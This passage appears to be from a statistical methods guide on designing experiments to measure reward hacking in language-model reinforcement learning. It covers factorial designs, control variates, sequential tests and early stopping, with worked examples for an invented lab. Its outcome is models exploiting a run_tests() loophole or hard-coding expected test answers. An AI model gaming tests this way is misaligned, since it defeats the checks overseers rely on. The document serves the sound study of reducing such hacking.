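
Wong and colleagues found less hacking on easier problems, so a lab might want to combine easier problems with a penalty. A factorial design trains some runs with neither change, some with each alone and some with both. The penalty's average effect is then

½ × [(both − easier problems only) + (penalty only − neither)],

where each name stands for the mean hacking rate in that group. The difference between the two brackets, without the ½, is the interaction.

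Every run contributes to both average effects. With 15 runs in each of the four groups, the invented lab would have about 80% power to detect a 15-point effect of either change. Two separate experiments would take 116 runs instead of 60.

The average can mislead when the effects of the two changes overlap. Suppose models hack 40% of the time with neither change, 10% with either one alone and 5% with both. The penalty then lowers hacking by 30 points on its own but by only 5 points when the problems are also easier, and the average of 17.5 points describes neither case. Since hacking rates can't fall below zero, the effects of two effective interventions will often overlap in this way. The lab should report all four group means, even though it has too few runs to test the interaction well.

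Wong and colleagues instead tested their combinations by making three changes to a monitored training recipe at once, then removing one change at a time. They did this in two further environments, medical chat and short biographies. With a probe monitor on the biographies, for example, hacking was slightly lower without the easier problems. This method suits a lab that has settled on a package and wants to know whether each part is worth keeping, but it doesn't measure what a change does alone.

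Removing one change at a time also uses runs less efficiently than a factorial design. Testing the original recipe, the full package and the three reduced versions with ten runs each takes 50 runs. If runs have a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimated effect of removing one change has a standard error of 8.9 points. A factorial with six runs for each of the eight possible combinations takes 48 runs and estimates each average effect with a standard error of 5.8 points. The lab can also block the factorial, as ReliaWiki's *Randomization and Blocking in DOE* describes, by putting one run of every combination into each block, which here would make six blocks of eight runs.

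The number of combinations doubles with every added change. Conway, Johnson and Maxwell warned of factorial experiments whose "dimensions dwarf the most powerful computer and the most lavish budget." In a fractional factorial design, the lab trains only a chosen subset of the combinations. With three changes, it could train each change alone and all three together, which is four of the eight combinations. But it could not separate the average effect of each change from the interaction between the other two, so this design is better for choosing which changes to study further than for deciding which to adopt.

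## Control variates: subtracting noise that can be predicted

Blocking needs runs that fall into groups, but a lab often has a number for each run instead, such as the share of hard problems that its data order puts into the first 20 steps. If that number partly predicts how much the finished model hacks, the lab can subtract the predictable part of the noise from each run's result. Simulation researchers call the number a control variate if they know its mean.

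*Comparing Systems*, a set of lecture slides (Goldsman, 2020), gives the example of estimating a population's average weight from a sample of people, using their heights. If the sample is taller on average than the population, its average weight is probably too high as well, so the estimate should be lowered.

Let Y be a run's final hacking rate and X the control variate. The adjusted outcome is

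Y − β(X − E[X]),

where E[X] is the mean of X over all seeds and β sets the size of the correction. Suppose hard problems make up 50% of the first 20 steps on average, but 52% on one seed. With a β of 4, the lab would subtract 8 points from that run's hacking rate. For any fixed β, the corrections average zero over seeds, so they don't bias the arm's mean.

The variance of the adjusted outcome is

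σ² − 2β·Cov(X, Y) + β²σ_X².

Its derivative with respect to β is −2·Cov(X, Y) + 2βσ_X², which is zero when β = Cov(X, Y)/σ_X². This is the slope of the straight line that best predicts Y from X. Substituting it gives

remaining variance = (1 − ρ_XY²)σ²,

where ρ_XY is the correlation between X and Y. Its sign does not matter, but its size matters a great deal because of the square. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, 0.5 removes 25% and 0.3 only 9%.

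These formulas are for averages. If the lab wanted to estimate something else, such as the mean hacking rate of the worst tenth of runs, the best β would generally differ from the ordinary regression slope, as Lam and Wang point out in *Control Variates Beyond Mean*.

### Adjusting a comparison between two arms

An experiment with two arms does not need to know E[X]. If the lab adjusts both arms with the same β, E[X] cancels from the difference:

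adjusted effect = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − β(X̄₁ − X̄₀).

Here Ȳ₁ and X̄₁ are the averages in the intervention arm, and Ȳ₀ and X̄₀ are those in the control arm. If the lab assigns runs to arms at random, X̄₁ − X̄₀ is zero on average, so the formula corrects only for chance imbalance. Statisticians call this covariate adjustment and usually do it with analysis of covariance, a regression of the outcome on the arm and the covariate. *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) proposed using data from before an experiment to detect smaller effects in tests on websites such as Bing. In medicine, several regulators have issued guidance on adjustment, according to *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance* (Kanata, Hagiwara and Oba, 2025).

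Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, calculate the number of subjects needed per group by multiplying the number a t-test would need by 1 − ρ_XY² and adding one. They simulated 6,400 trials for each of many combinations of size and correlation, and found that groups of about ten had too little power without the extra subject. In their example, a trial of arthritis drugs, patients' disease scores before treatment have a correlation of 0.7 with their scores 24 weeks later. Adjusting for the score before treatment lowers the number of patients needed from 126 to 64.

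The invented lab needs 29 runs per arm without pairing. With a covariate that has a correlation of 0.5 with the final hacking rate, the rule gives 29 × 0.75 + 1, or about 23 runs per arm, so the experiment would take 46 runs in total instead of 58. The table shows the results for other correlations.

| Correlation ρ_XY | Power with ten runs per arm | Runs per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 35% | 29 |
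| 0.25 | 36% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 23 |
| 0.75 | 64% | 14 |
| 0.9 | 94% | 7 |

A seed correlation of 0.5 saved more, because pairing removes a fraction ρ of the variance, while adjusting for a covariate removes ρ_XY². If a covariate captured all the lasting luck that paired runs share, ρ_XY² would equal the seed correlation, and adjustment would remove as much variance as pairing. Real covariates capture only part of that luck. Pairing also doesn't require the lab to know what the luck consists of.

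For the same reason, a lab that pairs its runs gains little from adjusting for the data order. Both runs in a pair have the same order, so X̄₁ − X̄₀ is exactly zero. Adjusting for the order can help only if the order changes the penalty's effect, for example if the penalty works better when hard problems come late. In that case the lab could use X as a control variate for the within-pair differences, but it would need to know E[X].

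### The cost of estimating β from a few runs

So far the formulas assume that the lab knows β. If it estimates β from the same runs, the estimate adds noise of its own. Szechtman (2003), in *Control Variates Techniques for Monte Carlo Simulation*, gives the exact cost when the outcome and the controls follow a joint bell curve. With n runs and q control variates, the remaining variance is

(n − 2)/(n − q − 2) × (1 − R²)σ²,

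where R² is the share of the variance that the controls jointly explain. With one control, R² is ρ_XY². The adjustment pays only if R² exceeds q/(n − 2). For one control and ten runs, or ten within-pair differences, that is 1/8, which takes a correlation above 0.35. Three controls would have to explain more than 3/8 of the variance.

The threshold is lower when two unpaired arms share one slope, because the runs in both arms help to estimate it. With ten runs per arm and one covariate, the factor is 17/16, and the adjustment reduces the variance if ρ_XY is above about 0.24. With 29 runs per arm, estimating the slope adds about 2% to the variance, so a plausible covariate does little harm even if it turns out to be useless.

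Rubinstein and Marcus (1985), in *Efficiency of Multivariate Control Variates in Monte Carlo Simulation*, also found that a relatively small number of controls worked well. A lab with several candidate features can use earlier runs to fit a model that predicts the final hacking rate from those features, then use the model's prediction as the single covariate. The lab then has to estimate only one slope from the new runs.

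The lab also has to name its covariates before training, as Borm and colleagues advise. With ten runs, a covariate unrelated to the outcome has a 5% chance of correlating with it beyond ±0.63. If the lab tried twenty unrelated features, there would be a 64% chance that at least one correlated this strongly. Choosing the covariate that makes the penalty look best would also raise the false-positive rate.

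### Which measurements a lab can use

In an experiment with one base model, using that model's hacking rate as a covariate removes no noise, because the rate is the same for every run and so can't predict differences between runs. Measuring it more precisely doesn't help. The rate could be a useful covariate in an experiment with many base models.

Features of the data order are valid because the seed fixes them before training and the intervention cannot change them. Their means are also easy to find, since a lab can generate thousands of shuffles without training. It is harder to find a feature that correlates strongly with the outcome. *SimHack*'s version of the coding environment has 992 problems and normally uses 16 per step, so the first 20 steps cover 320 of them. If half of all problems are hard, the share of hard problems in those steps has a standard deviation of only 2.3 percentage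 points across random shuffles. For a correlation of 0.5 in the invented example, β would need to be about 4.3. Three more hard problems among the first 320 would then raise the final hacking rate by about four points, which seems like a large effect. Features of the first few steps vary more, as do the positions of a few especially influential problems.

Measurements of the model are valid control variates if the lab takes them before the intervention starts. If the penalty begins at step 20, the lab can adjust for the number of hacking attempts in the first 20 steps. But if it begins at step 1, only the first batch of responses is certain to come from a model the penalty has not affected. At the untrained model's hacking rate, about four in five runs would have no attempts in that batch, so the measurement would barely help predict later hacking.

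Adjusting for a measurement taken after the penalty starts can subtract much of the effect the lab wants to measure, even though such a measurement may predict the final hacking rate much better than an earlier one. Suppose the penalty lowers the hacking rate by 10 points at step 100 and by 15 points at the end of training. If the lab adjusts for the rate at step 100 and β is 1.2, the adjusted effect is 15 − 1.2 × 10, or 3 points.

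Leaving out runs because of something that happened after the penalty started causes a similar error. Suppose that without the penalty, the hacking rate is 60% for half the seeds and 20% for the other half, so the control mean is 40%. The penalty lowers these rates to 50% and 0%, for a mean of 25%. If the lab compares only runs that hacked at all, it keeps every control run but only the worse half of the penalised runs. The control mean is still 40%, but the penalised mean is now 50%, so the penalty appears to raise hacking by 10 points when it actually lowers it by 15. Averaging only over seeds that reached a reward target, as *SafeExplorer* does in one comparison, carries the same risk.

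*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) shows that this bias can be of any size and in either direction. Its size depends partly on unmeasured differences between the runs or people left in the comparison, so collecting more data does not remove it. Of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 35 made this mistake by adjusting for or selecting on something that the treatment could have affected. Nine of them used a variable that their own analyses showed the treatment had changed.

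### Predicting when hacking will start

A simulator that predicted each run's hacking from its data order would make a good control variate. *SimHack* comes closest to such a simulator. Its 325 runs on LeetCode problems took about 9,000 GPU-hours and cover 33 recipes (combinations of starting model, problem order and training settings). Most of the runs use the run_tests() loophole. Twenty runs use another loophole, in which a response earns full reward for passing only the example tests in the prompt, so the model can hard-code the expected answers.

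Instead of running a language model, the simulator stores the probabilities that a response to each training problem will be correct, will hack or will do neither. It estimates the initial probabilities from the untrained model's responses. At each simulated step, it takes the next problems in the recipe's order and samples responses from these probabilities. It scores the responses to each problem against one another, much as GRPO does, and then adjusts the probabilities for all problems, because a rewarded hack on one problem can encourage hacking on others. It needs real runs only to fit the strength of these influences.

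The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, all with the same recipe. They then predicted the median onset step for eight recipes on a model with four billion weights, using 100 simulated runs for each. Two of the recipes used random orders of the problems, three used sorted orders, two used more responses per problem, and one used a lower learning rate. For comparison, the researchers trained ten real runs with each recipe, repeatedly split them into two groups of five, and used the median of one group to predict the median of the other.

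*SimHack*'s predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for predictions from five real runs. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. Both errors were exactly zero for the recipe with the lower learning rate, probably because its runs never reached the onset threshold and the study recorded their onset as the final step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The simulator's advantage is still large, but it partly reflects how unreliable a median of five runs is. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model would take.

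This makes the simulator useful for planning. A lab could check whether a recipe is likely to produce hacking within 400 steps before running the control arm. The researchers also used it to choose four new orders of the problems, which in real training delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four simpler orders. But a power analysis requires an estimate of the spread of outcomes, and the evidence that the simulator can provide one is weaker. *SimHack* estimated the step by which the earliest fifth of runs start hacking with a smaller error than five real runs on four recipes and a larger error on three, so a lab should not replace its pilot with simulated runs.

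The predictions can serve as a control variate only if they track differences between individual seeds, which *SimHack* does not test. It counts each random order as a separate recipe, so all ten runs of a recipe use the same order. The rank correlation covers only eight recipes, most of which differ in much more than the order of the problems. The results also suggest a limit on how much noise any feature of the data order can remove. For the two random orders, medians from different groups of five runs still differed by about 17% and 28%, although every run in a recipe saw the problems in the same order. That variation comes from sampled responses and other chance events, which the simulator cannot predict.

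A lab could test the idea with control runs that each use a different order. For each order, it would average the final hacking rate over many simulated runs, then correlate these averages with the real results. Twenty runs would give only a rough estimate of the correlation, as with the seed correlation. If the correlation held up, the lab could find E[X] by simulating thousands of random orders, since simulated runs take almost no compute. The prediction would also be valid in both arms, because it doesn't depend on anything that happens in the real runs.

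### Small models as cheap substitutes

Real runs of a smaller model could play the same role. The lab would train the small and the large model on the same n seeds, then train the small one on more seeds, N in all. The average over all N small runs replaces the unknown E[X]:

Ȳₙ − β(X̄ₙ − X̄_N).

This is called multifidelity estimation. Only the correlation between the two models matters. The small model may hack much more or much less than the large one, because a constant difference cancels between X̄ₙ and X̄_N. *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Khairy and Balaprakash, 2022) and *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) apply the method inside training rather than to compare finished runs. They use easily generated simulated experience to make an agent's learning signal less noisy.

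With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

σ² × ((1 − ρ_XY²)/n + ρ_XY²/N).

The extra small runs use compute that could have paid for more large ones. If a small run costs a fraction w of a large run, choosing the best n and N for a fixed budget shows that the method pays only when

ρ_XY > 2√w/(1 + w).

In *SimHack*'s dataset, each small-model run took about 13 GPU-hours and each large-model run about 49, so w is 0.27 and the correlation has to exceed 0.82 to save compute. Even a correlation of 0.9 would save only 18%. If the small runs used a hundredth as much compute as the large ones, a correlation above 0.2 would be enough, not counting the compute needed to estimate β.

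A correlation of 0.82 between models of different sizes seems unlikely, since several experiments found almost no correlation between runs of the same model on the same seed. *SimHack* predicted a larger model's results from a smaller one's, but that doesn't make such a correlation more likely, because it predicted typical onsets for whole recipes rather than differences between seeds. To compare two arms, the lab would have to train the small model with and without the penalty on every seed, and the difference between those two runs would have to predict the same difference in the large model. Small models are better suited to finding faults in the code and choosing which interventions to test at full size.

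### Using runs from earlier experiments

The lab can estimate the slope β from earlier runs. Fixing it before the experiment avoids the small-sample loss, and the value doesn't have to be exact, because any fixed slope between zero and twice the best β reduces the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, a slope 50% too large still removes 19% of the variance, compared with 25% for the best slope. This range also explains a finding by Borm and colleagues about trials that subtract each patient's starting score from the final score. Subtraction fixes the slope at 1, so when the two scores vary equally, it helps only if their correlation is above 0.5.

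Taking the mean of X from earlier runs is riskier. Suppose earlier runs averaged five hacking attempts in their first 20 steps, a software update has since raised the average to six, and the slope β is 3 points per attempt. The lab would subtract about 3 points too much from an arm's hacking rate. The error cancels when two arms are compared using the same slope. But if the slope is 3 in the control arm and 1 in the intervention arm, the penalty's effect looks 2 points smaller than it is, and more runs will not correct the error.

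*HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large set of earlier prompts in this way to make human evaluations of generative models more precise. It also describes how a change between rounds can distort a comparison. In its data, labelers' rates of agreement with experts ranged from below 0.4 to above 0.8, and two labelers who had rated one model did not rate the other, so a difference in scores could come from the labelers instead of the models. A safety lab would face the same problem if it changed its hack-counting detector between two sets of runs.

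Using old control runs in place of new ones is the greatest risk, because it confounds the penalty's effect with the effects of everything else that has changed since those runs. If the lab does this anyway, it should first train a few new control runs and check whether they hack at a similar rate to the old ones. That check can reveal a large change but will often miss a moderate one, because with five new runs and a standard deviation of 20 points, the new average alone has a standard error of 9 points.

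## Sequential designs: adding runs until the answer is clear

So far, the invented lab has chosen its number of runs before seeing any results. It could instead train a few runs at a time and stop once the answer is clear. If the penalty works much better than expected, this saves more than half the runs. But the usual significance test is designed for a single look at the data, so the lab can't simply repeat it after every batch.

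### Why adding seeds until p falls below 0.05 fails

Suppose the lab trains five runs per arm, tests the difference, and adds five more per arm whenever p is above 0.05, up to 25 per arm. A penalty that does nothing then has five chances to appear effective. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* tabulates the resulting false-positive rates for normally distributed outcomes. Two equally spaced tests raise the rate from 5% to 8%, five raise it to 14%, and ten raise it to 19%. Five separate experiments would have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The rate for five tests is lower here because each test reuses the earlier runs. With 1,000 tests the rate is 53%, and it approaches 100% if the lab keeps adding runs and testing.

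The error comes from using the observed difference to decide whether to continue. The lab can safely use the spread of the first runs instead. *Selecting the Best System* (Kim and Nelson, 2003) explains a 1945 theorem by the statistician Charles Stein that allows this for normally distributed outcomes. The lab trains ten runs per arm, calculates their standard deviation and uses it to fix the final number of runs. The t-test stays exact if the lab still uses the standard deviation from those first runs, with their 18 degrees of freedom. An estimate of 20 points would lead to 32 runs per arm, and an estimate of 26 points to 53. This takes three more runs per arm than the original calculation when the standard deviation really is 20, but the lab no longer needs a separate pilot.

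### Group sequential tests

A group sequential test looks at the data at a few planned points and uses stricter thresholds, so that the overall false-positive rate stays at 5%. Let z_k be the observed difference divided by its standard error at look k out of K. The two best-known rules, which *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets out, stop the experiment when

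Pocock: |z_k| ≥ c

O'Brien–Fleming: |z_k| ≥ c × √(K/k).

Each rule has its own constant c, chosen so that a treatment with no effect crosses the boundary at any look in only 5% of experiments. With three looks, c is 2.29 for Pocock and 2.00 for O'Brien–Fleming. The corresponding p-value threshold is 0.022 at every look for Pocock, while for O'Brien–Fleming it is 0.0005 at the first look, 0.014 at the second and 0.045 at the last. Because its batches are small, the lab should compare p-values from a t-test with these thresholds.

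The thresholds get stricter as the number of looks grows. For five looks, *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives a threshold of 0.0158 at every look for Pocock and 0.0417 at the last look for O'Brien–Fleming. It also lists the Haybittle–Peto rule, which is easier to remember. Under this rule, an experiment stops early only if p is below 0.001, and the last look uses the ordinary 0.05, so the overall false-positive rate can rise very slightly above 5%.

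A rule that makes it easier to stop early requires a larger maximum number of runs. With three looks and 90% power, the maximum for Pocock's rule is 15% larger than a fixed experiment, according to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*. At 80% power, it is about 17% larger. The O'Brien–Fleming rule adds only about 2%. For the invented lab, Pocock's rule would mean batches of 22, 22 and 24 runs (68 in all), and O'Brien–Fleming's would mean three batches of 20. With Pocock's rule, the lab stops after the first batch if the hacking rates in the two arms differ by at least 21 points. With O'Brien–Fleming's, it stops then only if they differ by at least about 38. The next table compares designs that all have about 80% power to detect a 15-point drop.

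| Design | Maximum runs | Average if no effect | Average if 15-point drop | Average if 30-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Pocock, three looks | 68 | 67 | 49 | 26 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, three looks | 60 | 60 | 51 | 35 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, also stopping if hacking has not fallen | 60 | 37 | 49 | 35 |

If the effect is exactly the 15 points the lab planned for, checking the results early saves only seven to nine runs on average. It saves many more when the effect is much larger. With Pocock's rule, the lab would usually detect a 30-point drop in the first batch of runs.

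Neither rule saves many runs when the penalty does nothing, since both stop early only for a significant difference. The last row of the table adds a futility rule, which ends the experiment at an early look if the penalised models hack at least as much as the controls. A useless penalty has an even chance of failing this check after the first batch. The check lowers the power to detect a 15-point drop by less than two percentage points and cannot raise the false-positive rate. However, the lab would learn less about a penalty that makes hacking worse, because it would stop before the evidence was conclusive.

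Stricter futility rules can lose much more power. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that naive early stopping for futility left power far below its 80% target. A single early look with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries there raised the maximum sample size from 500 per arm to between 502 and 519, depending on which reasons for stopping were allowed.

Machine failures or a cluster outage may prevent the lab from keeping to equal batches. An alpha-spending function allows for unequal batches by setting how much of the permitted 5% false-positive rate the test may have used by the time a given fraction of the data has arrived. The lab then calculates each threshold from the number of runs it actually has. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes these functions as a more flexible extension of the fixed rules.

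If the lab stops early because it has found that the penalty reduces hacking, it also has fewer runs for the test of coding performance, which needs about 14 per arm even if the penalty does no damage. The lab should therefore continue until the penalty has passed both tests or no runs are left. The performance test needs its own stopping boundaries because the lab checks the results several times.

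### AdaStop: adding runs with a permutation test

*AdaStop*, Mathieu and colleagues' test for deep reinforcement learning, combines planned looks at the data with a permutation test, so it doesn't assume that results follow a bell curve. The researcher chooses a batch size N, a maximum number of batches K and an error rate α. In the main experiments, N was 5 and K was 6, so each algorithm had at most 30 runs.

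After each batch, the test adds up the differences between two algorithms' scores over all the batches so far and takes the absolute value. It then shuffles the algorithm labels within each batch and recalculates the statistic. One batch with five runs of each algorithm gives 126 distinct splits. Two such batches give 31,752, so the software draws 10,000 shuffles at random instead of trying them all.

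The test divides the allowed error α equally among its K looks. At each look, the boundary is set so that shuffles crossing a boundary for the first time make up at most α/K of all shuffles. With α at 0.05 and six looks, α/K is 0.0083, just over 1 in 126. A decision after the first batch therefore requires the real split to be the most extreme of the 126, so every run of one algorithm must beat every run of the other. In the invented example, a 15-point drop would produce this complete separation only about 4% of the time.

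Very small batches can make an early decision impossible. With two batches of two runs each, even complete separation in the first batch is not enough to cross the stopping boundary.

To compare several algorithms, AdaStop takes the largest statistic over all undecided pairs and compares it with the largest statistic in each shuffle. If the observed statistic crosses the boundary, AdaStop marks that pair as different, removes it and recalculates the boundary for the rest. This limits the chance of even one false positive among all the pairs. AdaStop continues until it has decided every pair or reached the maximum number of runs.

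On HalfCheetah, five runs per algorithm were enough to distinguish two standard algorithms, SAC and PPO. On Hopper, the simulated hopping robot, ten runs distinguished SAC from two other algorithms, but 30 could not distinguish it from PPO. The paper describes SAC and PPO as performing equally on Hopper, although 30 runs may have been too few to detect a difference. Its later discussion contradicts this description, saying that SAC came out ahead in every environment. An optional rule lets the test accept early that two algorithms are alike. On a simulated walking robot, the rule reduced the maximum number of runs used from 30 to 10 without changing the conclusions.

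To measure power, Mathieu and colleagues repeatedly sampled from the large set of SAC and TD3 runs published by Colas and colleagues. With up to five batches of four runs per algorithm, AdaStop detected the difference 82% of the time and used an average of 12 runs per algorithm. A t-test with a fixed sample size needed 15 to reach 80% power. With up to six batches of five, AdaStop's power rose to 88% and its average to 14.5 runs. The average saving was modest, and an experiment that ran every batch would have used more runs than the t-test.

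AdaStop's guarantee for small samples applies when two algorithms have the same distribution of scores. If they have equal means but differently shaped distributions, the guarantee holds only as the batches become large. In one simulation with batches of five, two algorithms had the same mean score, but one distribution had a single peak and the other had two. AdaStop declared a difference up to about 10% of the time instead of 5%. When a tenth of one algorithm's runs had extreme scores, the rate reached 20%.

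Mathieu and colleagues consider the 20% acceptable for such a difficult case. It is more worrying in a safety experiment, because the lab might report a lower average hacking rate when a few much worse runs had cancelled out the improvement in the rest. Mathieu and colleagues recommend setting the maximum number of runs per algorithm to at least 30, which improves the approximation but does not remove the problem.

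### Choosing the best of several interventions

Simulation researchers often use methods called "ranking and selection" to find the best of several systems when they don't need to prove how much better it is. The experimenter chooses an indifference zone δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The method then guarantees, say, a 95% chance of picking the best system whenever that system leads the next best by at least δ.

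For systems with a known standard deviation σ, Kim and Nelson give the number of runs per system as

n = 2h²σ²/δ²,

where h depends on the number of systems and the required chance of success. With two systems and a 95% chance, h is 1.645. In the invented example, σ is 20 points, and setting δ to 15 points gives n = 10. The lab's original budget of 20 runs would have been enough for this question, whereas showing a significant difference with 80% power takes 58.

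The gap exists because selection doesn't guard against adopting a useless penalty. If the penalty and the control are equally good, a lab using selection will pick the penalty half the time. This matters because the invented penalty has drawbacks, so the lab needs evidence that it lowers hacking enough to be worthwhile. Selection would be the right approach if the lab had already decided to use one of three penalties with equal drawbacks. It would take 14 runs per penalty, or 42 in all.

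Goldsman, Kim and Nelson (2005), in *Statistical Selection of the Best System*, distinguish selecting the best system from screening, which narrows many systems to a small group that probably contains the best, and from estimating the differences between systems. Some procedures select the best system and give confidence intervals for how far the others fall short of it. Those intervals would help a lab that prefers a slightly less effective penalty because it is easier to implement. A lab that has to justify an intervention to others, or compare its benefit with a loss of performance, needs an estimate of the effect against a control arm. It can select a penalty first and then test it on new seeds, because the selected penalty's results in the selection stage are probably better than its true average.

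The Kim–Nelson procedure selects the best of k systems while dropping poor ones along the way. It starts with n₀ runs of each, and allows all systems to share the same seeds. For every pair, it calculates S², the variance of the differences within seeds. It also needs a constant,

h² = (n₀ − 1) × [(2α/(k − 1))^(−2/(n₀ − 1)) − 1].

After r seeds, it drops any system whose average is worse than that of another remaining system by more than

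W = max(0, (δ/(2r)) × (h²S²/δ² − r)).

If more than one system is left, each gets one more seed and the procedure checks again. The margin W shrinks to zero as r grows, so the procedure always ends.

For three penalties, ten starting seeds and an error rate of 5%, h² is about 8.5. If the runs are independent, S² is 800 and the first margin is about 15 points, so after ten seeds the lab would drop any penalty that trails another by more than that. The margin reaches zero after about 30 seeds. With a seed correlation of 0.5, S² would be 400, the first margin would be about 4 points, and the margin would reach zero after about 15 seeds. If two penalties are nearly equal, most of the later runs are used to choose between them, even though the choice hardly matters.

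Kim and Nelson compare two procedures on five policies for restocking an inventory, with δ set to $1,000 a month. The Kim–Nelson procedure dropped two policies after ten simulations each, a third after 16 and a fourth after 98, using 232 simulations in total. A procedure that screened the policies only once used 588. Both chose the cheapest policy. This is only one example of each procedure, so it does not show how many simulations the Kim–Nelson procedure saves on average.

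Common random numbers can help screening eliminate many more options. In *Let's Do Ranking & Selection*, Nelson (2022) screened 100 service rates for a queue with ten simulations each. Common random numbers reduced the number of remaining rates to three, compared with 16 under independent random numbers. Correlations between neighbouring rates were mostly above 0.85, far higher than most of those found so far in language-model training. Nelson also warns against repeating a one-time screening procedure with more and more simulations until one system remains, because this loses the error guarantee, just as adding seeds until p is below 0.05 does.

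### Confidence sequences: intervals that remain valid at every look

A group sequential test still requires the lab to plan its looks or the way it will spend its error. A confidence sequence allows it to look after every seed and stop for any reason. It gives a new interval at each look, and *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) states the requirement as

P(any interval in the sequence misses the true mean) ≤ γ.

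For a 95% confidence sequence, γ is 0.05. In 95% of experiments, every interval in the sequence contains the true mean, however long the experiment continues. An ordinary 95% interval has 95% coverage only for a single planned look at the data.

Sequential designs give wider intervals for the same number of runs. If outcomes are normally distributed and the standard deviation is known, an ordinary interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. The threshold for Pocock's rule is 2.29 standard errors with three looks and 2.41 with five. A common type of confidence sequence extends about 3.03 standard errors at the sample size where it is narrowest relative to an ordinary interval. With 29 runs per arm, this confidence sequence would give the invented lab a range of about ±16 points instead of ±10. Matching the ordinary interval's width would take about 2.4 times as many runs.

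A related test treats the accumulating evidence as a series of bets. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use this method to compare robot policies, the trained programs that control a robot. Applied to the invented lab, the test would start with a stake of 1 and, after each new seed, multiply it by

1 + ξ × (control hacking rate − intervention hacking rate).

The rates are fractions between 0 and 1, and so is ξ, the size of the bet. The lab may change ξ after each seed but must set it before seeing the next result. If ξ is 0.5, and on one seed the control model hacks 60% of the time and the penalised model 20%, the stake grows by a factor of 1.2.

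If the penalty does not reduce hacking on average, the stake cannot be expected to grow, whatever the betting strategy. Ville's inequality then implies at most a 1 in 20 chance that the stake ever reaches 20 times its starting value. The lab can therefore stop and declare a reduction when the stake reaches that level, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The outcomes must lie within known limits, as hacking rates do, but they don't need to follow a bell curve.

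For a true drop of 15 points, a betting test would need about 30 seeds per arm on average, even with the best fixed bet, while an ordinary one-sided test needs 23 for 80% power. The two numbers are not fully comparable, because the betting test would eventually detect the effect if the lab kept adding seeds. Still, a test that allows stopping at any time can need enough extra seeds to cancel out those saved by stopping early. Snyder and colleagues note that tests of this kind usually produce fewer false positives than they are allowed to.

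Their experiments show large savings because some of the differences were large. On five simulated tasks, they compared a pretrained robot policy with one trained from scratch. A fixed design would have used 2,000 trials. The sequential test used 598 when scores gave partial credit for unfinished tasks, although the comparison on one task was still undecided after all its trials. The best sequential method for yes-or-no outcomes used 1,280, which is another reason to record a graded outcome where possible.

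*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to ranking many policies. Each pair of policies starts with a share of the permitted error. When the test decides a pair, that pair's share passes to the undecided pairs, which makes them easier to decide. The method also directs new trials towards policies whose ranking is unclear. On one set of four real robot policies, it needed about half as many trials as a sequential test with a Bonferroni correction. The saving varied widely in simulations. Ranking ten policies took 3,259 trials instead of 5,191, but ranking five took 1,554 instead of 1,683.

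In both papers, a trial is one attempt at a task by a trained policy. Snyder and colleagues distinguished a PPO policy from a DDPG policy on HalfCheetah after eight attempts each. For a claim about an intervention, however, each step of the test has to add a new training run in each arm. Testing responses one by one would also save the invented lab very little, because testing uses so little of its compute. Testing one by one makes more sense when each test requires a physical robot or a human reviewer.

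### Stopping a run before training ends

The methods so far help the lab decide whether to start more runs. Stopping a run partway is a different decision, because it changes the outcome being measured. If the lab ended every run at step 200 instead of 400, it could train twice as many models with the same compute. But suppose that, on every seed, hacking begins around step 100 without the penalty and around step 250 with it. At step 200, the lab would see no hacking in the penalised models and might conclude that the penalty prevents it, even though all of them would be hacking by step 400. Adding seeds would make the lab more certain of this wrong conclusion, because the new penalised runs would also stop before hacking begins.

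Delays of this kind are plausible, since Wong and colleagues saw hacking begin later on easy problems than on hard ones. Hacking rates on the easy problems hardly changed between steps 400 and 800. This is better evidence that 400 steps were enough in that condition than a flat curve at step 200 would have been, but it doesn't show that 400 steps are enough for every intervention. Before a lab shortens its runs, it should train several in each arm well past the proposed stopping point.

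Stopping only some of the runs is riskier than shortening all of them. If researchers end the clean-looking runs in the intervention arm to save compute, they miss the late failures they are looking for. If they end runs that seem about to hack, even a survival analysis gives biased results, because it assumes that the stopped runs would have gone on to hack at the same rate as the others.

A lab can safely end a run once its outcome is settled. If the outcome is the onset step, the lab can stop when hacking passes the threshold and meets any rule about how long it must last. A run that stops at step 100 of a planned 400 uses only a quarter of its planned compute. If the outcome is the final hacking rate, the lab can't stop at onset, because a model that has begun to hack may hack more or less by step 400. The invented lab measures the final rate, so it has to finish all its runs except those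 that have collapsed, which it counts as hacking regardless.

### Compute, waiting time and exaggerated effects

If the lab has enough processors to train all 58 runs of the fixed design at once, it gets its answer in the time one run takes. For a 15-point drop, the O'Brien–Fleming design takes about two and a half times as long on average and saves only about seven runs. Those seven runs would take 56 to 84 GPU-hours in Wong and colleagues' coding environment, so most labs would probably prefer the faster answer. Procedures that add one run at a time are slower still. Kim and Nelson note that checking for elimination after every result would lose much of the benefit of parallel processors.

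If the lab can train only 20 models at a time, the fixed design also takes three rounds, so the early looks cause no delay. For large models, looking early can save time. Zheng and colleagues' largest runs took 44 hours each, so a lab that could train only one such model at a time would save almost two weeks by avoiding seven runs.

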